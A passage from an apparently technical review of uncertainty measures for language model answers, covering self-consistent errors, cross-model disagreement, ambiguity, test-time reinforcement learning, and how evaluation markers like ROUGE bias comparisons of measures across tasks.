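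Another difference is what the estimate is compared with. Zhang and colleagues measured error relative to the model's results on the same 500 questions, whereas Dorner and colleagues want to know how the model does on questions of that kind in general. The general estimate also depends on which 500 questions happened to be chosen, and a judge can't remove that source of error. If f is the fraction of questions with labels and R² is the share of the variation in correctness that the signals explain, the gain for the general estimate is

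gain = 1 / (1 − (1 − f) × R²)

The gain can never exceed 1 / f, where f is the fraction of questions with human labels. With 200 labels for 500 questions, the maximum is 2.5, so the reported gain of 5.4 can't apply to questions in general. The average gain was 2.1 in simulations that drew new questions every time. These simulations used artificial signals, so they don't show how many labels a real judge would save.

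LACE's results therefore don't contradict the limit. But for a fixed set of questions, a gain of 5.5 would normally require signals that explain about 82% of the variation in correctness. With one set of weights for all the questions in a benchmark, the gain was only 1.57, which corresponds to about 36%. Most of the benefit came from letting the weights vary across questions, and it isn't obvious why the best weights should change so much with, for example, the length of a question.

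The gain also depends on borrowing information from similar questions. When the researchers used 50 labels in total to estimate accuracy separately for each of 11 school grades in a science benchmark, LACE's gain was between 0.34 and 0.65, which means it did worse than the labels alone. Each grade had fewer than five labels on average, which isn't enough to fit six weights. The parcel company would be in a better position if it checked 400 messages split equally among its four message types, because it would have about 100 labels for each type.

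Judge calls are cheap compared with human checks. LACE uses nine calls per output, which together cost about 4 cents with Opus 4.6 and about a tenth of a cent with Llama 3.1 8B. For 10,000 outputs, that comes to roughly $410 with Opus or $13 with Llama, not counting the cost of generating the other models' answers.

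## When does agreement between answers mislead?

Agreement between a model's answers is poor evidence that they are correct if the model makes the same mistake every time, if it settles on one reading of an unclear question, or if its training rewarded agreement. Disagreement can mislead too, because a question may have several good answers.

### The same wrong answer every time

Suppose a parcel went missing in Hull, but the company's model answers "the Leeds depot" in every sample. The vote share is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0, as they would be if Leeds were correct.

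In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if 15 more samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all mean the same as it. They test whether answers match by checking entailment in both directions. If even one sample differs, they call the error inconsistent. The classification depends partly on the number of samples. A model that gives a different answer 2% of the time would still produce 15 matching samples 74% of the time.

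Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error on trivia and science questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be ones that sampling can't reveal. The models date from 2024, and the trend may differ for newer ones.

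To test how well existing measures detect these errors, the researchers built two test sets for each model and dataset. In one set, all the errors were self-consistent, and in the other, all were inconsistent. The sets had equal numbers of errors and of right answers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four models and both kinds of question. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states.

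| Measure | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition on wrong answers that the samples agree on. If every wrong answer has an entropy of zero and a tenth of the right answers have a higher entropy, the AUROC is 0.45. The drops for measures based on token probabilities or internal states are more informative, because these errors aren't defined by either. Those measures still detect some of the errors that sampling misses. *The DECK Taxonomy* sorts errors by whether the samples agree and whether the token probabilities are high, because a different combination of measures detects each of the four resulting kinds.

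### Comparing answers with other models

Self-consistent errors are often specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This overlap is much lower than on multiple-choice questions, partly because free-form answers can be wrong in many more ways. The multiple-choice figures also covered only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Llama may have correctly answered many of the questions that Qwen got wrong.

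Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a measure that needs only the text of the answers:

self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity between the model's own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and other models' answers

cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − self-disagreement

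If the company's model always answers "the Leeds depot", its self-disagreement is 0. If two other models name Hull and York, and answers that name different cities have a similarity of 0.3, the total uncertainty is 0.7, all from cross-model disagreement. If both models had instead named Leeds in different words, with a similarity of 0.9, the total uncertainty would be 0.1.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on ten tasks with five open models of seven to nine billion parameters. They compared two samples from each model with ten samples from one model, so both measures used ten samples. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than self-disagreement on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on conversational questions and 0.13 on German–English translation. On short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even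 among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, wrong answers had more cross-model disagreement than right ones.

The effect on accuracy was smaller. When a system rejected the most uncertain fifth of its answers, its accuracy on HotpotQA was 69.2% using total uncertainty and 66.2% using self-disagreement. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, total uncertainty did worse, at 73.0% compared with 75.0%. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gains on such tasks to questions with several valid answers or to differences in answer style. Models may also share the misconceptions, in which case comparing their answers wouldn't help.

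Cross-model disagreement worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72 across tasks). If the models get different questions right, one model's correct answer may differ from the others' wrong answers. A company should therefore compare models that are all reasonably good at its task.

### What internal states add

A second model can also help without generating any answers. In Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe, it reads the question and the first model's answer once, and a probe uses its internal states to predict whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of this prediction and the one from the first model's own probe:

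score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

Adding the second model raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other dataset, and from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes trained on the same one. For science answers from Qwen2.5-7B, adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the second model, the best value of λ was 1, which excludes the first model's states entirely.

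All these probes need labeled answers for training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, avoid training with a fixed formula. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a vector for every token. Their method averages these vectors over the answer's tokens, which gives one vector h per layer, and then measures the path from the input vector h₀ to the last layer's vector h_L:

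score = (1/L) × Σₗ [M(hₗ, hₗ₊₁) / M(h₀, h_L) − A(hₗ, hₗ₊₁) / A(h₀, h_L)]

M is the distance between two vectors and A is the angle between them. The score is high when the path makes a long detour with small changes of angle, a pattern Wang and colleagues found typical of correct answers. A second version treats each step as a complex number with magnitude M and angle A, then takes the magnitude of the average. This makes the score less sensitive to one unusually large step.

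The formula was compared with ten other label-free measures on seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The second version had an average AUROC of 0.75 on mathematics, compared with 0.66 for the best of the ten. On reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension, it averaged 0.64 to 0.65, compared with 0.55 to 0.59. The calculation takes about a millisecond per answer.

However, on mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, the first version had an AUROC of 0.38, which is worse than guessing, while the second reached 0.77. A company without labels wouldn't know it had picked the wrong version. The ten measures also didn't include semantic entropy, and Wang and colleagues didn't test self-consistent errors separately. The evidence for trained probes is therefore stronger for this problem.

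### Several good answers and unclear questions

Comparing models doesn't solve the problem of questions with several good answers, because two models can both be right and still disagree. To study such questions, Goloburda and colleagues started with ones that have a list of correct answers, such as the names of the two main factions in the English Civil War. They then wrote three versions of each question, keeping the topic the same.

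For the first version, GPT-5 added details until only one answer on the list was correct. For the second, it wrote the question so that any one answer on the list would be correct, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." For the third, it removed a key detail from the first version, so that nobody could answer without asking what the question meant. People checked all three and rejected or rewrote the bad ones.

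The table shows one measure of each type, with PRRs averaged over five models. A response to an unclear question counts as correct only if it asks for clarification.

| Measure | One clear answer | Several valid answers | Clear and unclear questions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
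| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| CoCoA with mean token entropy | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 | 0.400 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

When a question has several good answers, as with the desert animals, each answer is less probable and the samples agree less. Both effects lower the scores of measures that combine probability with agreement. This may be why CoCoA does slightly better than semantic entropy on clear questions but worse when all three types are mixed.

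The models usually answered one interpretation of an unclear question, so uncertainty scores for these answers were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. A threshold that rejects most wrong answers would therefore still accept many answers to unclear questions.

The PRR of stated confidence varied more between models than that of any other measure. On clear questions, it was 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B. When some questions were unclear, stated confidence was the best measure for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 14B, so some models seem able to detect a missing detail even though they don't respond with a clarifying question.

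### Why entropy stops measuring knowledge

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give a mathematical explanation. Let p* be the true distribution of answers to a question, and p the model's distribution after grouping answers by meaning. The total uncertainty is the cross-entropy of the two distributions, which splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

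KL(p* ‖ p) = Σᵢ p*ᵢ ln(p*ᵢ / pᵢ)

H(p*), the entropy of the true answer distribution, is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part, which comes from missing knowledge, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

If only one answer is correct, H(p*) is zero and the divergence is −ln p(correct answer). A model that spreads its probability evenly over four answers gives the correct one at most 0.25, so its divergence is at least 1.39. High entropy therefore guarantees that the model lacks knowledge, but low entropy on a single question doesn't guarantee that it has knowledge, because it may give a wrong answer high probability. Confident errors add so much to the average loss that a model with a low average loss can't make many of them, though it can still make some self-consistent errors.

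The guarantee disappears when several answers are valid, as this example with two possible answers shows.

| True distribution | Model's distribution | Model's entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1, 0 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.61 |

Higher entropy goes with a larger divergence in the first two rows and a smaller divergence in the last two. The model's entropy alone isn't enough to determine which case applies.

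Tomov and colleagues tested this with true distributions estimated by counting how often English Wikipedia states each fact. By this estimate, a model asked to name one component of the fire triangle should answer heat 35% of the time, fuel 36% and oxygen 29%. They measured how often, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score was also the one where the model's answers diverged more from the true distribution, with 0.5 being chance. Averaged over six models, semantic entropy scored 0.82 on single-answer trivia but only 0.55 on 468 questions with several valid answers and 0.61 on 2,553 ambiguous ones. The score for disagreement among three models fell from 0.86 to about 0.50 and 0.59, and the score for probes of internal states fell from 0.74 to 0.59 and 0.62.

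These results are worse than Goloburda and colleagues', probably in part because the two tests measure different things. A model that always answers "oxygen" is always right, but its divergence is large because it never mentions heat or fuel. The parcel company needs a correct answer and has little reason to care whether the model gives each valid one as often as Wikipedia does, so Goloburda and colleagues' test is more relevant to it. In that test, the measures became less useful but still did better than chance.

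### Measuring ambiguity separately

One solution is to estimate how ambiguous a question is and interpret the uncertainty score accordingly. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, train one error predictor on ambiguous questions and another on clear ones. If a is the estimated probability that a question is ambiguous, then

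error score = (1 − a) × clear-question predictor + a × ambiguous-question predictor

Adding information about ambiguity raised the PRR of some uncertainty measures by more than 0.10. It helped even on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset that researchers usually treat as unambiguous, although about 16% of its questions leave out a necessary detail. But both predictors need labeled answers, and ambiguity is hard to detect. For Llama 3.1 8B, no single uncertainty measure or count of answer groups detected it with an AUROC above 0.59. Predictions from the model's internal states reached 0.73 on one dataset but only 0.56 on TriviaQA.

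Sampled answers might agree even when the question is ambiguous. If a customer with two missing parcels asks "Where is my parcel?", a language model could guess "Leeds" for both parcels. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) describes a way to measure this ambiguity without labeled answers. A program prompts a language model for possible clarifications of the question, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy of the groups. In the parcel example, the clarifications would name different parcels and so fall into different groups.

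On three benchmarks, this method detected ambiguous inputs with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for methods that also generate an answer to each clarification. It used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. An AUROC of 0.633 is still low, so the company would ask many customers for details it didn't need. The method also doesn't cover clear questions with several valid answers.

### Agreement produced by training

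Agreement can also rise because a developer trains the model to agree with itself. Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, improves a model on unlabeled questions. For each question, the program samples several answers, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards the samples that match it. This makes the model more likely to give that answer, and the program repeats the process.

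Suppose five of eight samples say "Leeds" and three say "Hull". In the version that Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, analyze, the update for answer a is

update(a) = (share of samples giving a) × (reward for a − share of samples giving the most common answer)

The reward is 1 for Leeds and 0 for Hull, so the update is 5/8 × (1 − 5/8) = 0.23 for Leeds and 3/8 × (0 − 5/8) = −0.23 for Hull. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the updates would be the same if the parcel were in Hull.

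Voting also amplifies small differences. If the model answers Leeds 60% of the time and Hull 40%, Leeds wins about 71% of eight-sample votes, counting each tie as half a win. As training continues, the vote share approaches 1 and the entropy approaches 0, whichever answer wins. A company that accepts answers with a vote share of at least 0.8 would then accept nearly all of them.

Training a model toward its most common answer helps when that answer is usually right. It can also help when some majorities are wrong. Hwang and colleagues cite Wilson and colleagues (2026), who explain that inconsistent errors on different questions tend to cancel out when training combines their updates. Errors that push the model in the same direction wouldn't cancel.

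Agreement is most likely to mislead on hard questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. Rewarding a wrong majority answer makes the model give it more often, so the next vote is more likely to be wrong too. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an early period when a minority of the model's answers are still correct. After that period, the wrong majority is nearly impossible to reverse.

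Hwang and colleagues studied how early the outcome is settled. They trained three models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later switched to another answer. If two answers start close together, random variation in the first few votes can determine the winner. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own adjustable score, the chance that the second-placed answer wins is approximately

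P(second-placed answer wins) = P(Z > g / (σ√η))

Z is a standard normal variable, g is the initial gap between the two scores, η is the training step size, and σ measures the noise from voting. If g is half of σ√η, the answer that starts behind wins about 31% of the time. Smaller steps make the initial leader more likely to win, which helps only if that answer is correct.

In a real network, answers share parameters, so an update to a third answer can also change the gap between the first two. Hwang and colleagues measured this effect before training and predicted the winners better than a logistic model fitted to the actual outcomes. Their method doesn't show whether the winning answer is correct, so a company would still need other evidence to stop a wrong answer from winning.

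Some newer methods change the reward. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority vote discards all information about the other answers, even when one of them is correct. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) links samples according to whether their answers match, how similar their reasoning is and how confident the model was, then rewards the most closely connected group. Mehrish and Vascon prove that a correct minority can receive the reward if its links are strong enough. But a wrong group with similar, confident reasoning could receive it in the same way, and if every sample is wrong, no reweighting can recover the correct answer.

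*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* instead uses an external tool to check the samples and gives verified ones more weight in the vote. This can correct a wrong majority because the tool's evidence doesn't come from agreement between the model's answers. The parcel company could similarly check each answer about a missing parcel against its tracking records before rewarding it.

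## How are the measures themselves tested, and which work on which tasks?

Researchers test label-free measures on answers they have marked right or wrong, so every published ranking depends on the marking method. Changing that method can remove most of a measure's advantage over guessing. No measure does best on every task, and many published differences between measures are too small to act on.

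A typical test has thousands of free-form answers, too many to mark by hand, so a program compares each one with a reference answer. It either counts shared words, usually with ROUGE-L, or uses a judge model to check whether the two answers mean the same thing.

### How ROUGE marks answers

ROUGE-L measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, so marking answers right or wrong with it requires a threshold. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) uses 0.3 and gives examples of correct answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked right.

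ROUGE scores an answer by the words it shares with a reference answer, so it can misjudge whether the answer is correct. In one example, a model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied with a correct 12-word sentence ending in "1813". The reference was just "1813", so the texts share one word, and ROUGE marks the answer wrong with a score of 2 × 1 / (12 + 1) = 0.15. In another example, a model was asked how many episodes a television season had and replied "23 episodes". This is incorrect, but the reference was "24 episodes", so the texts again share one word, and ROUGE marks the answer right with a score of 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.50.

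If the reference is a single word, a correct answer of n words gets a ROUGE score of 2 / (n + 1). Answers of six or more words therefore score below the 0.3 threshold and are marked wrong even when they are correct.

BLEU, another word-overlap score, can be worse. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that the standard program for BLEU returns zero if either text has fewer than four words. Most reference answers in their question sets have only one or two words, so even an exact match to one of these gets zero.

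### The same measures under two markings

*The Illusion of Progress* compares ROUGE with a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to about 11,600 questions. The questions come from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia) and SQuAD (questions about passages, asked here without the passages). The table gives AUROCs on NQ-Open. Eigenscore and eRank measure how varied a model's internal states are, Eigenscore across several samples and eRank within one answer.

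| Measure | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

The paper says perplexity's score for Mistral fell by 45.9%, but this divides the difference by the lower score. The fall is 31% of the original score. Since guessing scores 0.5, it may be more useful to compare the margin above guessing, which shrank by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

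The ranking of the measures also depends on the marking method. Semantic entropy ranks last of the five for Mistral and fourth for Llama with ROUGE marking, but first for both models with judge marking.

Mistral's results changed more because it often ignored the instruction to answer briefly. It got 7.8% of the NQ-Open questions right when marked by ROUGE and 39.0% when marked by the judge. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, the figures were 20.9% and 35.8%. The examples nearly closed the gap for Llama, which got 28.1% right by ROUGE and 29.2% by the judge. With the examples, Llama's perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.78 on the three datasets whether ROUGE or the judge marked the answers, while Mistral's still fell from 0.78 with ROUGE to 0.64 with the judge. ROUGE is therefore acceptable for marking answers only when a model reliably answers in the same short form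 as the references.

To find out whether the judge or ROUGE was right, the researchers had three people check 200 of Mistral's answers. The judge had an agreement score of 0.72 with the people, and ROUGE had 0.14. But the researchers chose the answers to include cases where the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so these scores don't show how well either performs on ordinary answers.

A random sample gives much the same result. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) had four people mark each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between pairs of people was 0.83 to 0.86. A 72-billion-parameter judge model agreed with them almost as well, at 0.80 to 0.85, but ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 reached only 0.20 to 0.21.

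When Santilli and colleagues asked for complete sentences, ROUGE with a threshold of 0.5 gave nearly every answer the same mark, so its kappa was zero. Some well-known papers used this threshold, including the one in which Duan and colleagues tested their token weights. These papers' results aren't necessarily wrong, because the threshold is less of a problem when answers are shorter.

### How length bias inflates a result

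If a marker's mistakes were random, they would not favor any measure. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common and the marker flips each mark with probability p. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If p is 0.1, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. Both move toward 0.5, but the better measure stays ahead.

ROUGE's mistakes depend on answer length, and so do many uncertainty scores, which can make a useless score look good. Suppose a model gives four right and four wrong answers, and half of each group are long. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so using it as an uncertainty score gives an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the grader rejects every long answer but judges the short ones correctly, so it accepts only the two short right answers. Of the six it rejects, four are longer than the accepted answers and two are equally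 short, so the measured AUROC rises to (4 + 2 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.83.

Santilli and colleagues prove the general result that a test overstates a measure's AUROC if the marker tends to accept wrong answers when the measure is confident and reject right ones when it is uncertain. If the mistakes go the other way, the test understates it. The error doesn't average out over more questions.

They then looked for this bias in tests of four models with about seven billion parameters. ROUGE-L marks had rank correlations of −0.5 to −0.7 with answer length, while the judge's marks had almost none. The uncertainty score based on the probability of the whole answer had a correlation of 0.9 with length, so ROUGE marking gives that score an unfair advantage.

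*The Illusion of Progress* shows that such an advantage is easy to produce. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, without changing any facts, raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

Using a model to judge answers can cause a similar problem. If the same model computes the uncertainty score and marks the answers, it may assign high confidence to its own mistakes and also mark them as correct. Writing style might also affect both a judge's marks and the confidence that a model states. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking a judge's marks against people's marks before using the judge on a new task.

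### Length as a baseline

*The Illusion of Progress* found that answer length did nearly as well as some elaborate measures, even when a language-model judge marked the answers. The comparison uses AUROCs averaged over three datasets, with example answers in the prompt.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
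| Average length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of the ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

The average length of ten samples beats Eigenscore on Mistral and comes within 0.02 of semantic entropy. Without the example answers, semantic entropy's lead over average length is larger, at 0.08 for Llama and 0.07 for Mistral. The spread of lengths is the best of the length measures for Llama and the worst for Mistral, so a company without labels wouldn't know which length measure to use.

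By contrast, Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last among the measures when a judge marked the answers. The results may differ because their prompts asked for one brief but complete sentence, which probably left less variation in length for a measure to use.

Refusals may also be part of the reason length looks useful. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a wrong answer, and Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when it had examples to follow. A refusal is often a full sentence, while a normal answer in that test was a word or two. Length could therefore be partly detecting refusals, which a program can recognize without any uncertainty score.

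Output length takes no extra computation to measure. A test that doesn't include it as a baseline can't show whether a more elaborate measure detects anything beyond length.

### Making the tests harder to bias

A researcher can make a measure look better, intentionally or not, by choosing a marker that favors it. Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each measure finished in the top three on question-answering tests, first using an average over several judges and then using whichever marker suited the measure best. Perplexity's share of top-three finishes rose from 12.5% to 44.4%, and answer length's share rose from 31.2% to 56.2%.

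Their main remedy is to mark the answers with several judge models and prompts, compute the AUROC separately for each, and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, which is as large as many of the differences between published methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than ten added little. All the judge calls in their experiments cost about $40. However, judge models share many mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove those.

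Another remedy is to use tasks that a program can mark exactly, for example by running tests on code or checking whether a text satisfies a formal constraint. Ielanskyi and colleagues also propose two tests that need no marking. In one, a measure should give higher uncertainty to questions that have no answer. In the other, uncertainty should rise as more of the words in a passage are shuffled. These tests show whether a measure reacts to harder inputs, but not whether it can detect wrong answers to ordinary questions.

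Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, summarize the results of many tests. Each combination of model and dataset is treated as a game between two measures, and the measure with the higher score wins. A measure rated 400 points above another has odds of about ten to one of doing better on a given combination. But a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.1, so a high rating doesn't guarantee a useful advantage.

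No measure was rated best on every kind of task. Length normalization hurt performance almost everywhere except in the shuffling test, and weighting tokens by relevance usually hurt too. For code, the probability of the whole answer and Eigenscore both did well. Simple measures were often competitive, especially outside question answering.

### Results by task

The LM-Polygraph benchmark gives the most detailed comparison by task. For tests that need token probabilities, Vashurin and colleagues used the base versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, which were not trained to follow instructions. They report the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), calculated over rejection rates up to 50%.

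Three of the measures in the next table need explaining. Average similarity, which Lin and colleagues call Deg, uses an entailment model to compare every pair of samples and averages the results. SAR combines the token weights that Duan and colleagues developed with similarity between samples. Claim-conditioned probability, or CCP, looks at the other tokens that the model might have written at each position:

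CCP = p(same meaning) / (p(same meaning) + p(contradiction))

Suppose a model writes that a parcel is "lost", a word it gave a probability of 0.5. It gave "missing" 0.3, "delivered" 0.1, and words that neither agree with "lost" nor contradict it 0.1. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) divides the total for "lost" and "missing", which agree, by the total for all the words that agree or contradict. The result is 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89, so the choice between "lost" and "missing" doesn't lower the score. The method then multiplies these values over all the tokens.

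The table leaves out measures that need training examples. Scores are PRRs averaged over the two models, except in the last row, which gives AUROCs averaged over five combinations of model and language. "Answer probability" means the probability of the whole answer. There is no standard rule for when a difference matters, so the last column counts only differences that average at least about 0.1 and favor the same measure in every test. The threshold is about 0.1 because one measure's PRR often varies by that much between models.

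| Task | Best measure | Alternative | Large enough to act on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Answer probability, 0.50 | Average similarity, 0.38 | Yes |
| Trivia | Average similarity, 0.65 | Answer probability, 0.60 | No |
| Questions about a conversation | Average similarity, 0.36 | Answer probability, 0.31 | No |
| School mathematics | CCP, 0.48 | Average similarity, 0.31 | Yes |
| Translation, marked by COMET | SAR, 0.44 | Answer probability, 0.40 | No |
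| Translation, marked by AlignScore | Average similarity, 0.26 | Answer probability, 0.10 | Yes, if AlignScore is the right marker |
| News summaries, marked by AlignScore | Average similarity, 0.30 | Answer probability, −0.02 | Yes, with caution |
| Claims in biographies | CCP, 0.69 | Probability of the claim, 0.60 | Yes |

For trivia and questions about a conversation, the extra 0.05 hardly justifies generating and comparing several samples, since the answer probability comes with the first answer. In mathematics, avoiding average similarity matters more than choosing CCP over the answer probability, because CCP leads by only 0.07.

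The translation results depend on which metric scores the translations. COMET is trained to predict human ratings of translations, while AlignScore measures whether one text supports the facts in another. Average similarity has a lower PRR than SAR when COMET is used (0.32 compared with 0.44), but a higher one when AlignScore is used (0.26 compared with 0.14). A company that cares about natural wording could therefore reasonably choose a different measure from one that cares only about facts.

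The reversal is even larger for summaries. One measure compares a summary's probability with and without the article. For Stable LM, it had a PRR of 0.61 with ROUGE-L as the quality score, by far the best result, but only 0.04 with AlignScore.

The summaries were also very poor, with an average AlignScore of 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral, out of a maximum of 1. The test therefore shows which measures can find the few passable summaries among many bad ones. The results may not apply to a model whose summaries are mostly good.

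The claims test excluded sampling measures because Vashurin and colleagues argue that new samples may not mention the same claims. CCP's lead is therefore only over other single-output measures, and the test doesn't show how CCP compares with sampling methods on long answers.

Results that pool several tasks can be misleading. For outputs of more than 210 characters, average similarity had a PRR of 0.63 across all tasks, compared with 0.26 for the answer probability. But average similarity never exceeded 0.31 on translations or summaries separately, with the same marker. The pooled figure is probably so high because the measure can tell the bad summaries from the mostly good translations, but that wouldn't help a company decide which summaries to reject.

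### When the service returns only text

Vashurin and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini using only the text it produced. On multiple choice, the best way of asking the model for its confidence had a PRR of 0.44, compared with 0.32 for the best measure of agreement among samples. Agreement did better on trivia (0.60 compared with 0.55) and on questions about a conversation (0.36 compared with 0.28).

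The advantage of stated confidence on multiple choice may not hold for another model. It shrank to 0.07 for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral and disappeared for Stable LM. Results also depend on how the model is asked for its confidence. Six ways of asking GPT-4o-mini gave PRRs from 0.23 to 0.44 on the same questions.

### Other models and settings

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 measures on trivia, school mathematics and code, using five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, with and without written reasoning. Average similarity and a related measure, EigV, did best overall. EigV is a continuous count of the different meanings among the samples, equal to 1 if they all match and to the number of samples if none do.

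The measure that performs best overall may not be the best for a particular task. Ou and colleagues found that the results depend on the task and on whether the model reasons before answering. In LM-Polygraph, average similarity was among the weaker measures on the same kind of mathematics problem. For a company with only one kind of output, a measure's result on that kind is more useful than its average across tasks.

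Most of this evidence comes from small open models. The two studies of length bias used models with seven or eight billion parameters, and LM-Polygraph used small models and GPT-4o-mini. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is much larger, but it dates from 2024, and none of these comparisons includes a leading model from late 2026.

A model's size can change how well a measure works. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) worked better for larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, but in LM-Polygraph's tests of Mistral and Stable LM it was often no better than random. Ou and colleagues found that larger models had lower uncertainty on every measure they tested, so a threshold chosen for a small model could accept too many answers from a large one. When larger models are wrong, they are also more likely to repeat the same wrong answer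 across samples, so the sampling measures that do well in these tests may be less useful for them.

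## How can a system choose a measure from the task?

A system can choose a measure by working out what kind of object the answer is, such as a label, a date or a list, and how serious each kind of mistake would be. The distance between the model's sampled answers can then serve as the uncertainty score. In the published methods, however, a person still makes both judgments for each task.

### Turning text into an object with a distance

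The most general version of this idea comes from Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*. Suppose the parcel company asks a model when a parcel will arrive and samples five replies. A program extracts the date from each reply and ignores the wording. It measures the distance d between two dates in days, then looks for the answer a with the lowest Bayes risk, which is the average distance to the M samples:

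risk(a) = (1/M) × (d(a, ℓ₁) + d(a, ℓ₂) + … + d(a, ℓ_M))

Here ℓ₁ to ℓ_M are the sampled dates, and the lowest risk is the uncertainty score. If the samples are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 May, the best answer is the median, 12 May, and its risk is (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.2 days. If the samples are 2 May, 9 May, 12 May, 30 May and 20 June, the best answer is still 12 May, but its risk is 14 days. The vote share is 0.2 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a model that is unsure by a day or two from one that is guessing.

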